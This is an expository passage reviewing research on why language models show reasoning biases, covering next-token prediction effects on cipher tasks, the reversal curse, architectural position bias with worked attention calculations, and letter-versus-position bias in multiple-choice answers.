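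Researchers can also look for the documents behind a bias in an ordinary model. Influence functions estimate how a model's predictions would change if it were retrained without a given document. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations on pretraining data did not check whether the highest-scoring documents actually had the property in question. A document that scores highly for a biased syllogism about dogs would support the imitation account if it did so because it contains a similar fallacy, but it might score highly just because it is about dogs.

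Evidence about whole training stages is less specific. Itzhak and colleagues conclude from their 2025 experiments that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases. The imitation account predicts this, but pretraining also involves the prediction objective and a particular architecture, so the result doesn't show that the text's content is responsible.

### Biases that run against the human direction

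Models' biases only partly match people's, whereas they should run in the same direction if models simply copied biased judgments. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on eight biases and found answers consistent with the human bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Some of the biases described earlier run in the opposite direction to people's, particularly in newer models.

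A reversed bias can't be a copy of the usual human mistake, but it could still come from human text. Books and websites warn readers about well-known biases, and a model trained on many such warnings might overcorrect. Post-training could also reverse a bias that the base model had learned from human text. In that case, the base model should still show the bias in the human direction.

With these additions, though, the imitation account risks explaining any result, because a human-like bias could be attributed to copying people's mistakes and a reversed bias to copying their warnings. Testing the account requires establishing beforehand whether the training text mostly displays each bias or mostly warns against it, and then predicting the bias's direction.

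## The pressure of next-token prediction

Language models also make errors that people rarely write down, and imitation alone can't easily explain those. The training objective might, but there is a difficulty. Over a long enough text, the average loss defined earlier splits into two parts:

average loss = H(text) + D(text, model)

H measures how unpredictable the text is, and no training can reduce it. D measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the text, and is zero only when the two are identical. The best possible predictor therefore matches the text's probabilities exactly. If 20% of writers give the wrong price in the bat-and-ball puzzle, the predictor gives that answer 20% of the time and adds no errors of its own.

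Real models fall short of this ideal because their training is finite and people use them on prompts unlike most of the training text. An account based on the objective has to explain what happens in those cases. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that the frequency of text then affects how models perform on tasks where it is irrelevant. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-token prediction.) They compare this effect to human back pain, which biologists partly attribute to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs.

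### Why common answers win

Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The version with a shift of 13, called rot-13, is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers. Decoding it has exactly one right answer, so it should make no difference whether the hidden message is an ordinary sentence or a strange one. The argument that it will make a difference has four steps:

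1. The model's task is to find the output with the highest P(output | input), the probability of the output given the prompt.
2. By Bayes' rule, this is the output with the highest P(input | output) × P(output). The second factor is how common the output is as a piece of text, whatever the prompt.
3. For a perfect decoder, P(input | output) is zero for every output except the correct one, so P(output) has no influence.
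4. A trained network's estimates are rarely exactly zero. Some wrong outputs stay in the running, and P(output) helps to decide between them.

McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the network calculates the two factors separately, only that its behaviour should look as if it did.

One of their test messages reads "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" In rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose that a model has decoded everything except "bjy", and that its knowledge of the cipher is good but imperfect. With invented probabilities, the two candidates compare as follows:

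| Word | How common it is here | Estimated chance of being encoded as "bjy" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| own | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| owl | 0.0005 | 0.9 | 0.00045 |

The model gives "own" 11 times the probability of the correct word, "owl", even though "owl" is a 90 times better match for the letters "bjy". To decode the message correctly, it would have to put the probability of "own" turning into "bjy" below 0.0009. The same model would almost always decode "bja" correctly as "own", so its accuracy depends on whether the right answer is the more common one. GPT-4 made this error, writing "own" instead of "owl".

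Frequency is a sensible guide when a language model has to guess, but relying on it is an error when the model could have worked out the answer. The same is true of judging a syllogism by whether its conclusion is believable.

McCoy and colleagues also predict that a model will be less accurate on rare tasks than on equally difficult common ones, because it has seen fewer examples of them and its estimates will be noisier. They expect rare inputs to lower accuracy less than rare outputs, since networks can often apply what they have learned to unfamiliar inputs.

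### Ciphers, acronyms and sorting

To vary the probability of the answer, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site. They replaced some words with unlikely ones to make a second set, then shuffled the words of that set to make a third. GPT-2, an older language model, confirmed that the three sets differed in probability. The models had to recover each sentence from a disguised version. For acronyms, the answer was a single word that was either common or rare. GPT-4, in its June 2023 version, had these accuracies:

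| Task | Most probable answers | Least probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

The errors also went in the predicted direction. When the researchers changed one word of an ordinary sentence to an unlikely one, as in the "owl" example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the ordinary word more often than they gave the correct one. GPT-4 could hardly decode a cipher with a shift of 10, and one of its answers was the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. This fits the argument, because a model with almost no information about the input can rely only on P(output).

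A second group of tests compared common tasks with rare variants of similar difficulty:

| Common task | GPT-4 | Rare variant | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 3 | 76% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

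The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The common alphabet shifts are 1, 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 13, and GPT-4 scored at least 50% on these three but under 3% on the other 22. The difficulty of the task can't explain why GPT-4 did so much worse with a shift of 2 than with shifts of 1 and 3. Sorting is a useful control because web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, with scores of 82% and 80%. However, GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which doesn't fit the pattern because 13 is by far the most common shift in the web text the researchers counted.

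Rare inputs had a smaller and less consistent effect, as predicted. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13, its accuracy was 21% for ordinary sentences and 11% for improbable ones.

The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and found the same general pattern. Claude 3 could decode some rare shifts, but it was still most accurate with a shift of 13.

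McCoy and colleagues attribute the effects to next-token prediction partly because it takes up most of training. However, all five models had been tuned as assistants, and the researchers did not compare them with base models. They also did not test people. They expect that people would also read "owl" as "own", since readers often correct implausible sentences without noticing. But they doubt that people would show such large gaps in performance between equally difficult ciphers, because someone who understands one shift can apply the same method to another.

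None of these tasks measures a classic bias, and the argument extends to some classic biases better than others. In a syllogism test the answer is "valid" or "invalid", and neither word becomes more common because the conclusion is believable. Frequency would have to affect an earlier step, for example if the model treated a familiar-sounding conclusion as a sign of a good argument. The argument fits anchoring better. If a number that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again, a model that is unsure of Gandhi's age has a statistical reason to favour answers near the number in the prompt. This would be consistent with Owusu and Feldman's finding that models anchor less where they are more certain, although other explanations could predict that too.

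### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was an early test of whether reasoning training removes these effects. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1 on some of the same tasks. It did much better than earlier models, and on the original task pairs it scored about as well on the rare variants as on the common ones. Its accuracy at joining second letters was 99.9%, compared with 3% for GPT-4.

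The probability of the answer still affected o1's accuracy, which in the cipher task was 92% for the most probable sentences and 47% for the least probable. Differences between common and rare tasks also returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, o1 was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order when every word began with "i".

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but reported its length in tokens, which gave a second measure of difficulty. On all four tasks that varied the answer's probability, o1 tended to use fewer of these "thinking tokens" when the answer was probable. It also used far fewer for first-letter than for second-letter acronyms, even though it got nearly all of both right. McCoy and colleagues suggest that frequency could influence how o1 writes its chain of thought, as it does any other text, or how o1 chooses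 between several lines of reasoning, with o1 preferring one that leads to a more plausible-looking answer.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the full set of tasks on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. Related evidence is thin:

- *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) includes a cipher test with a shift of 12. In one condition, GPT-4o, a 2024 model without reasoning training, got 36% of natural texts and 20% of random ones exactly right.
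- *CipherBank* (2025) tested models including DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and found many errors in decoding names. Names are hard to guess from context, so this is what the frequency account would predict, but the errors could have other causes.
- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes an earlier finding that models copy a repeated pattern less accurately when it consists of rare tokens, even though copying requires no knowledge of what the tokens mean. It also warns that rare tokens differ in other ways, such as being longer.

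Current models can solve far harder problems than the original tasks, and a model that can run code can decode a cipher without predicting the message. Accuracy on these tasks may now be too close to 100% to show a difference. If so, the number of thinking tokens would be the better measure.

### Learning "A is B" without "B is A"

The reversal curse is a different kind of failure. A model that learns from its training text that the fictional Daphne Barrington directed the film "A Journey through Time" may be unable to say who directed that film. Text that gives her name first trains the model to predict the title from the name, but not the name from the title.

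The reversal curse concerns stored facts. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) note in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that strong models can often reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. The curse is therefore closer to missing knowledge than to a reasoning bias, but it is a useful test case because researchers can change the training objective and see whether the error disappears.

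Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, did this with invented facts. In their simplest test, they trained small networks from scratch on facts linking 1,000 entities through 20 relations. The training text stated nearly all the facts in both directions, so a network could learn that the relations were reversible, but it gave 200 facts in one direction only. The networks then had to complete those 200 in the other direction. The researchers compared three kinds of training:

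- With ordinary next-token prediction, accuracy was near 0%.
- With masked language modelling, in which the network fills in blanks using the text on both sides, it was 100%.
- With a hybrid method, it was 99.5%. Here each training example contained a copy of the sentence with parts blanked out, followed by the complete sentence, and the network learned to predict the complete sentence token by token.

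When the researchers never blanked out the name that answers the reversed question, accuracy fell to 0% under both of the successful methods. The methods worked only when training required the network to predict that name from the rest of the fact.

The results were less clear-cut with pretrained models. On fictional celebrities, masked language modelling reached 86.4% and the hybrid method 45.0%, while next-token prediction again stayed near zero. However, each figure comes from a different model. BERT, an older Google model, learned by filling in blanks. The base version of Gemma 3 4B learned by next-token prediction, and its instruction-tuned version learned by the hybrid method.

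Masked language modelling also changes the architecture, because it removes the causal mask. The hybrid method keeps the mask and still trains the network to predict the next token, but it rearranges the text, so it could equally count as a change of training data. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues that the next-token objective has no built-in direction, and reports that models trained on reversed text can learn about as well as those trained on normal text. The curse therefore seems to depend on the objective together with the order in which the text states each fact.

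Jeon and colleagues add the architecture to this list. They study masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks over several rounds and suffer less from the reversal curse. Filling the blank in "___ is B" teaches such a model to infer A from a B on its right, but the reversed question, "B is ___", puts B on the left. They prove for a one-layer network that the learning can carry over to the reversed question because the network stores the link between B and A in the same place for both word orders. Position affects only how strongly attention retrieves that link. Two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, behaved as this explanation predicts.

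The reversal curse persists in models trained in the standard way, as the near-zero Gemma result shows. Stating facts in both orders can prevent it, and *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a remedy that keeps next-token prediction. Web text probably states most famous facts in both orders already, which would limit the problem to obscure ones. Even a successful remedy may not give the model a unified grasp of a fact, since Coda-Forno and colleagues found that their repaired models still appeared to store the two directions separately.

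### Separating the objective from the text

*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two training objectives, next-token prediction and masked diffusion, using the same data and the same amount of computation. It examines how the models learn and how well they write, but not their biases.

There is reason to expect that a diffusion model would share the sensitivity to probable answers. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains that both objectives model the probability of whole texts, next-token prediction from left to right and masked diffusion in random order. A common sentence should have a high probability under either objective, so P(output) should affect the answers of both kinds of model. McCoy and colleagues also expect this sensitivity in any system that models text, and an effect of task frequency in any system that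 learns from statistics. Their results are evidence for the pressure of modelling text in general, whereas the reversal curse depends more on predicting text in one direction.

Researchers can test whether frequencies in the training text cause the errors by changing those frequencies. Apart from the answer-probability tests, much of McCoy and colleagues' evidence is a correlation between accuracy and counts from web text. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) show how such correlations can mislead in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*. They trained models on artificial languages in which they could set how often a given property occurred. Relying on naturally varying frequencies led to wrong conclusions about how much data a task needed, because other features of the data varied at the same time.

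*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) comes closest to showing that a common pattern can cause a systematic error. The training data mostly followed a simple copying rule, which a rarer rule sometimes overrode. For part of training, the models did worse than chance on cases where the rarer rule applied, so they were applying the common rule there rather than guessing. The effect was temporary, and its relevance to ordinary pretraining is still an open question.

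In real language, changing how often a pattern appears does not always change a model's preference for it proportionately. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) further trained GPT-2 on text with altered proportions of two sentence patterns, as in "explained the rule to her" and "explained her the rule". Tripling the conventional pattern shifted the model's preference by 0.73 on the study's scale, while tripling the unconventional one shifted it by only 0.29 in the opposite direction. The model responded to frequency without simply matching it, though this result concerns grammar in a small model.

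A comparable experiment on anchoring would need at least four models. Two would train on ordinary text and two on text edited so that a number, once mentioned, is no more likely than usual to appear again. One model in each pair would learn by next-token prediction and the other by filling in blanks. If the edited text reduced anchoring under both objectives, the cause would be how often numbers repeat in the text rather than the direction of prediction. If anchoring instead differed between objectives when the text was the same, that would be evidence that the objective itself contributes, provided the two models had the same attention mask.

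## Position bias and the transformer architecture

The imitation and prediction accounts attribute biases to a model's training. According to the architectural account, some biases exist before training starts because of how a transformer passes information between tokens. The best evidence for this account concerns position bias, a model's tendency to use information better when it appears in some parts of a prompt than in others. This counts as a reasoning bias because a fact's place in the prompt should not affect the answer. It is distinct from a preference for certain answer letters.

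### The U-shaped curve

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave language models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage contained the answer, and the researchers varied its place in the list. Accuracy was usually highest when this passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. Moving the passage could lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by more than 20%. With 20 or 30 passages, its worst result was below the 56.1% it scored with no passages.

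Base models also produced the U-shaped curve, so the curve does not require tuning. Models that read the prompt without a causal mask, as T5 does, were fairly insensitive to position when the prompt was no longer than the texts they had trained on, but they also produced a U-shaped curve on longer prompts.

The effect of position varies more among newer models. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally favored material near the end of the prompt, and that in long prompts they often used the middle better than the start. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) measured how much of the benefit of a piece of evidence remains when it is placed in a long prompt instead of a compact one. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B kept almost none of the benefit when the evidence was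 at most positions in the beginning and middle, but all of it when the evidence was in the final tenth.

The weakness in the middle of long prompts persists, though. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that in prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the Hunyuan-A13B base model was particularly bad at predicting an answer when the relevant passage was between 30% and 80% of the way through.

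### Three tokens and two layers

In a transformer with random weights, attention has not yet learned to pick out relevant tokens, so each token attends roughly equally to itself and every earlier token. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) uses this to calculate how much each token influences the last token, which the model uses to predict the next one.

Take a prompt of three tokens. After one layer of averaging, each token is a mixture of the original three:

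| State after one layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second position | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Third position | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the second layer, the third position averages these three rows:

- Token 1: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 11/18
- Token 2: (0 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 5/18
- Token 3: (0 + 0 + 1/3) / 3 = 2/18

The first token has the most influence because its information reaches the last position both directly and through the second position, which already contains some of it.

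Real transformers also have residual connections, which add each token's previous state to the output of the attention layer. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, explains that they let a token keep its own identity for longer as the layers mix it with others. Suppose that half of each new state comes from the residual connection and half from averaging. After one layer, the mixtures are:

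| State after one layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second position | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Third position | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

In the second layer, the third position takes 1/6 of the first row, 1/6 of the second and 2/3 of its own:

- Token 1: 1/6 + 1/24 + 1/9 = 23/72
- Token 2: 1/8 + 1/9 = 17/72
- Token 3: 4/9 = 32/72

The influence is now greatest at the end and smallest in the middle, which is a small U.

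### Longer prompts and deeper networks

For a prompt of L tokens and a network of H layers, let α be the proportion of each new state that comes from attention. Chowdhury's general formula for the influence of token j on the last token is

influence(j) = Σᵣ C(H, r) αʳ (1 − α)ᴴ⁻ʳ Aᵣ(j)

Information can travel through attention in some layers and along the residual connection in the others. The number of layers where it goes through attention is r, which runs from 0 to H, and C(H, r) is the number of ways to choose those layers. Aᵣ(j) is the influence after r layers of pure averaging:

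Aᵣ(j) = C(L−1, j−1) Σₘ (−1)ᵐ⁻ʲ C(L−j, m−j) / mʳ

Here m runs from j to L. For the first of three tokens, with two layers, this gives 1 − 2/4 + 1/9 = 11/18, as before.

In a very long prompt, a token's influence under pure averaging approaches the curve (ln 1/x)ᴴ⁻¹ / (H−1)!, where H is the number of layers and x is the token's position as a fraction of the prompt's length. With two layers, a token 1% of the way through the prompt has 4.6 times the average influence, one halfway through has 0.69 times, and one 99% of the way through has 0.01 times.

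The U shape in the three-token example depends on the number of layers and tokens. With four layers instead of two, the influences become about 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20, so the curve again slopes down from the start. With two layers but four tokens, they are 49/192, 37/192, 31/192 and 75/192. The second-to-last token now has the least influence, as it does in longer prompts. This simple model therefore predicts a steady decline followed by a jump at the last token, whereas accuracy in the 2023 experiments began to recover well before the end.

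### From collapse to a U

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented the first general theory in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. It left out residual connections, but it did not assume that a token weights all earlier tokens equally. Softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, never gives a weight of exactly zero. Every token therefore takes at least a small proportion ε of its new state from the first token, which can attend only to itself. They proved that after t layers, the influence of token j on any later token is at most a constant times (1 − (j−1)ε)ᵗ. As layers are added, the influence of every token except the first shrinks toward zero.

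This result offers an explanation for attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. When each token can attend only to a window of recent tokens, the theory still predicts a collapse onto the first token of the whole text, which is where earlier experiments had found the sink, rather than at the start of each window. When every token can attend to a fixed group of opening tokens, the theory predicts that the whole group keeps its influence, and experiments had found sinks on all of them. Replacing softmax with a function that can output zero also weakened the sinks.

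Deep trained models still use tokens after the first, however, and Wu and colleagues identified this mismatch as an open problem. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) addresses it by adding residual connections and letting the attention proportion, λ, differ between layers. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the outcome for an infinitely deep network depends on the sum of λ over all layers. Later tokens keep some influence if the sum is finite, but all influence still collapses onto the first token if it is infinite. A constant λ of one half gives an infinite sum, which is why the small U above disappeared when two more layers were added. Real networks have a limited number of layers, so for them the theorem describes a tendency.

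To test the theory, they calculated how strongly the probability of a model's predicted next token responds to a small change in each token of the prompt. This response is a gradient, the standard measure of influence in this research. They did this for ten pretrained models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters, on up to three collections of text. They then compared the measured curves with predictions, using the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one curve into the other, as a fraction of the prompt's length:

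| Assumption about residual connections | Average distance from measured influence |
|---|---|
| None, as in the theory of Wu and colleagues | 0.62 |
| Fixed at one half | 0.60 |
| Measured separately for each layer | 0.09 |

Residual connections alone barely improve the prediction, so the important factor is their strength in each layer. But Herasimchyk and colleagues took these strengths from trained models. Chowdhury calls the argument partially circular because training may have produced some of the U-shaped bias that the theory attributes to the architecture.

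Chowdhury's own test used networks with random weights. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B, the gradients formed a U-shaped curve across a 2,048-token prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.99 with the theory. The gradients in untrained GPT-2 models had the same shape. This is the most direct evidence that position bias can start with the architecture, because these networks had not seen any text.

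The U remained in the pretrained versions. In Qwen2-0.5B it was deeper, and the ratio between the highest and lowest influence rose from about 100 to about 1,000. The region of high influence at the end also widened to cover the last 10–15% of the prompt, making the curve look more like the one from the accuracy experiments. The architecture was the same before and after, so these changes must come from training. Chowdhury suggests that tokens in the middle also receive weaker learning signals, so a model is slower to learn to use them. Another possible reason is that the most recent words are usually the most helpful for predicting the next one.

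Herasimchyk and colleagues in turn object that Chowdhury's model, by assuming equal attention and a constant α, produces the decline and final jump described above instead of a broad U. The two papers make a stronger case together than either does alone, because Chowdhury finds a U without any training, and Herasimchyk and colleagues show that a similar mechanism can closely match the influence curves of trained models.

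### The role of position encodings

Most transformers also have a position encoding, which gives attention explicit information about word order. GPT-2 adds a different vector to the token embedding at each position. Many current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each token's vectors by an angle proportional to its position before attention compares them, so the comparison depends on the distance between tokens. ALiBi, used in models such as BLOOM and MPT, lowers the attention score between two tokens more the farther apart they are.

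RoPE tends to favour nearby tokens, so researchers have often blamed it for models' weakness in the middle of the context. Chowdhury removed it from the untrained Qwen2 network and found almost the same U-shaped curve, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between the two versions. In an untrained network, the vectors that RoPE rotates are equally likely to point in any direction, so rotating them makes no difference on average.

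This argument no longer applies once training has given the vectors preferred directions. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that any encoding that favours recent tokens moves influence towards the end of the prompt. Wu and colleagues calculate how this effect balances against the causal mask for ALiBi in a network without residual connections. If the penalty per token is m and there are t layers, the most influential token is about t / (eᵐ − 1) positions back. With m = 0.1, that is 228 tokens for 24 layers and 456 for 48. Adding layers therefore moves influence towards the start, and a stronger penalty moves it towards the end. A U-shaped bias can arise without position encodings, but they help to determine its shape in a trained model, and Chowdhury accepts that changing RoPE may still be useful.

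### Influence and accuracy

The theories explain how much influence tokens have on a model's output, whereas Liu and colleagues measured whether models answered correctly. A gradient shows how much the output would respond to a small change in a token, but a token with little influence on average could still be decisive when it holds the answer. Chowdhury does not claim that gradients directly measure retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between the two for future work.

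Training can also compensate for the architecture. *LongCrafter* (2026) tests how well versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, tuned on different data, find a relevant document among 20. Those tuned on *LongCrafter*'s examples were almost perfect wherever the document was. With other training data, accuracy fell as the document moved towards the end, to about 71% for one Llama model and 40% for one Qwen model. The tuned versions of each model share an architecture, so the difference comes from the data. The falling accuracy contrasts with the preference for recent material found in other tests of Qwen models.

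Further pretraining on long texts also considerably reduced Hunyuan-A13B's weakness in the middle of long prompts, according to *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*. Poor accuracy in the middle therefore does not have to persist, even though Chowdhury found that the U persists through pretraining.

The architectural account also applies only to position, because equal averaging treats all tokens alike, whatever they mean. It might help explain why a number at the start of a prompt has a strong effect, but not why a model would prefer a believable conclusion to an unbelievable one in the same place.

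### How training data can create position bias

Information is not spread evenly through ordinary text. News articles, for example, put the main facts first, so a model could learn from them that the beginning matters most. The clearest test of this idea comes from dense retrievers, which find relevant documents by turning each document and query into a vector and comparing the two. Many retrievers favour information at the beginning of a document, including some without a causal mask.

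Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight models with a variety of architectures on about 41,000 examples each. In one version of the training data, the information that answered the query was always at the beginning of the document. In others, it was always in the middle, always at the end, or evenly spread. In all eight models, the bias followed the data. The table gives ranking scores for Qwen3-0.6B, on a scale from 0 to 1:

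| Relevant information in training | Score for early information | Score for late information |
|---|---|---|
| Always at the beginning | 0.672 | 0.407 |
| Always at the end | 0.415 | 0.702 |

Training on evenly spread data reduced sensitivity to position by 56–87% compared with the worst of the skewed versions. Some models kept part of their original tendency, so the architecture did have some effect. The result may not fully apply to chatbots, because retrievers compress a whole document into one vector and Yu and colleagues changed only the final training stage.

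Wu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with small attention networks that had to find the matching item in a list of eight. When the training data had no position bias, the networks favoured the start, and deeper networks favoured it more. Networks with position encodings showed a U-shaped bias, favouring both ends over the middle, only when the matching item was always first or last during training. Networks with only a causal mask learned to favour the first position but not the last, which suggests that the architecture makes some biases easier to learn than others.

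The demands of the task can have the same effect as the order of the data. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, trained two GPT-2 models and a Llama model from scratch to recall lists of 64 nouns. People remember the beginning and end of such lists best, so the researchers borrowed their tasks from experiments on human memory:

- When the models had to recall the whole list in any order, they were almost perfect at every position, though they tended to start with the first words.
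- When they had to recall only the last one to seven words, they did better on words nearer the end.
- When they had to do both, the GPT-2 models produced a U. The Llama model, which was larger, still recalled nearly everything, but started from both ends of the list.

The first result is hard to explain by architecture alone. These transformers have the causal mask and residual connections that produce a U-shaped position bias in untrained networks, yet they recalled the middle of the input almost perfectly once the task required it.

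Salvatore and colleagues also found signs that the architecture contributes to position bias. A recurrent network, which reads words one at a time, strongly favoured the start of the list when trained to recall all of it. T5, which reads the list in both directions, did not. Disrupting the attention layers with sinks removed the GPT-2 models' advantage in recalling the start of the list and worsened their recall across the whole list, but had no significant effect when the task was to recall only the last few words. In these experiments, the preference for the start depended on both having to remember the whole list and reading it from left to right, while the preference for the end came from what the task rewarded.

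## Why models favour certain answer options

Each position in a multiple-choice list usually has its own letter, so a model that picks the last of four options too often may favour either the last position or the letter D. Option-selection bias covers both preferences. The U-shaped curve in the previous section concerns only position, so the architecture can explain only the part of the bias that comes from position.

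*PageRecall* (2026), a study of question answering from scientific papers, has this ambiguity. Its system answered 50 questions and chose A 8 times, B 8, C 12 and D 22, although the correct answers were probably spread about evenly. Because the options were shown in only one order, either preference could explain the result.

### Telling a label from a place

Suppose the question is which city is the capital of Australia, and the options are Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Perth. One model leans towards the letter D and another towards the last place in the list. The table shows which city each bias favours:

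| Version of the list | Bias towards the letter D | Bias towards the last place |
|---|---|---|
| A Sydney, B Melbourne, C Canberra, D Perth | Perth | Perth |
| Correct answer moved: A Sydney, B Melbourne, C Perth, D Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
| Letters reversed: D Sydney, C Melbourne, B Canberra, A Perth | Sydney | Perth |
| No letters: Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra, Perth | None | Perth |

Models answer multiple-choice questions more accurately when the correct answer is moved to the slot they favour, which reveals a bias. Researchers have to rearrange or remove the option letters to find out whether the letter or the position causes it.

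Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, did all of this with 20 models, which are now several generations old. They first moved every correct answer in MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, to the same letter. Accuracy changed considerably:

| Model | Original order | All A | All B | All C | All D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
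| Llama 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon 40B | 51.8% | 46.3% | 45.2% | 64.8% | 47.9% |
| Falcon 40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

With every correct answer at A, Llama 30B beat GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was 14 points better in the original order.

Zheng and colleagues measured the imbalance by calculating a model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, then taking the standard deviation of the four figures. For GPT-3.5-Turbo this was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters left it almost unchanged at 5.1, but removing them reduced it to 1.0. Across all 20 models, removing the letters reduced the imbalance by 6.4 points on average. The researchers concluded that a preference for certain letters was the main cause, and that a preference for certain positions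 also existed but varied irregularly between models and tasks. In Llama 2 13B, removing the letters raised the imbalance from 7.5 to 9.6, perhaps because the two preferences had partly cancelled each other out.

Removing the letters also changes how a model answers. For the open models, the researchers normally compared the probabilities of the four letters, but without letters they had to compare the probabilities of the full option texts. Average accuracy fell by 2.1 points, and the new scoring method could account for some of the drop in imbalance. The test with shuffled letters avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion, at least for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

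### Why letter frequency is not enough

The simplest explanation for a label preference is that some labels are more common in text. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions that "A" might appear more often in English than "D". *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) suggests that an apparent preference for the start of a numbered list could be a preference for low numbers, which are more common than high ones. McCoy and colleagues applied the same reasoning to ciphers, where an uncertain model falls back on the more common output.

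However, the four original Llama models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, learned from the same data but did not share a letter preference. Neither did the three Llama 2 models. If letter frequency alone determined the preference, all the models in a family should favour the same letters, so frequency can't be the whole explanation, though it could still contribute. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the preference depends on a complicated interaction between the content and order of the training data, the size of the model and the training settings.

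### Estimating the preference and dividing it out

Each model's preference was fairly stable across subjects, which suggested a way to correct for it. Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of two parts:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option next to that letter)

The prior is the model's preference for a letter, whatever the question. PriDe estimates it by rotating the options so that each appears next to each letter once, then taking the geometric mean of each letter's probabilities. Because every letter is paired with the same four options, the model's beliefs about the options cancel out, leaving only the prior.

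For example, imagine a model that, judging by content alone, would give Canberra a probability of 0.7 and each of the other cities 0.1. Its prior is 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for D. The researchers see only the combined probabilities:

| Position of Canberra | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
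| D | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Geometric mean | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The last row recovers the prior. The model chooses Canberra in every order, so its accuracy on this question would not reveal the bias.

On a harder question, the same model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.40, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.35. Dividing these by the prior gives 1.00, 0.33, 0.75 and 3.50, which rescale to 0.18, 0.06, 0.13 and 0.63. The correction changes the model's answer from A to D.

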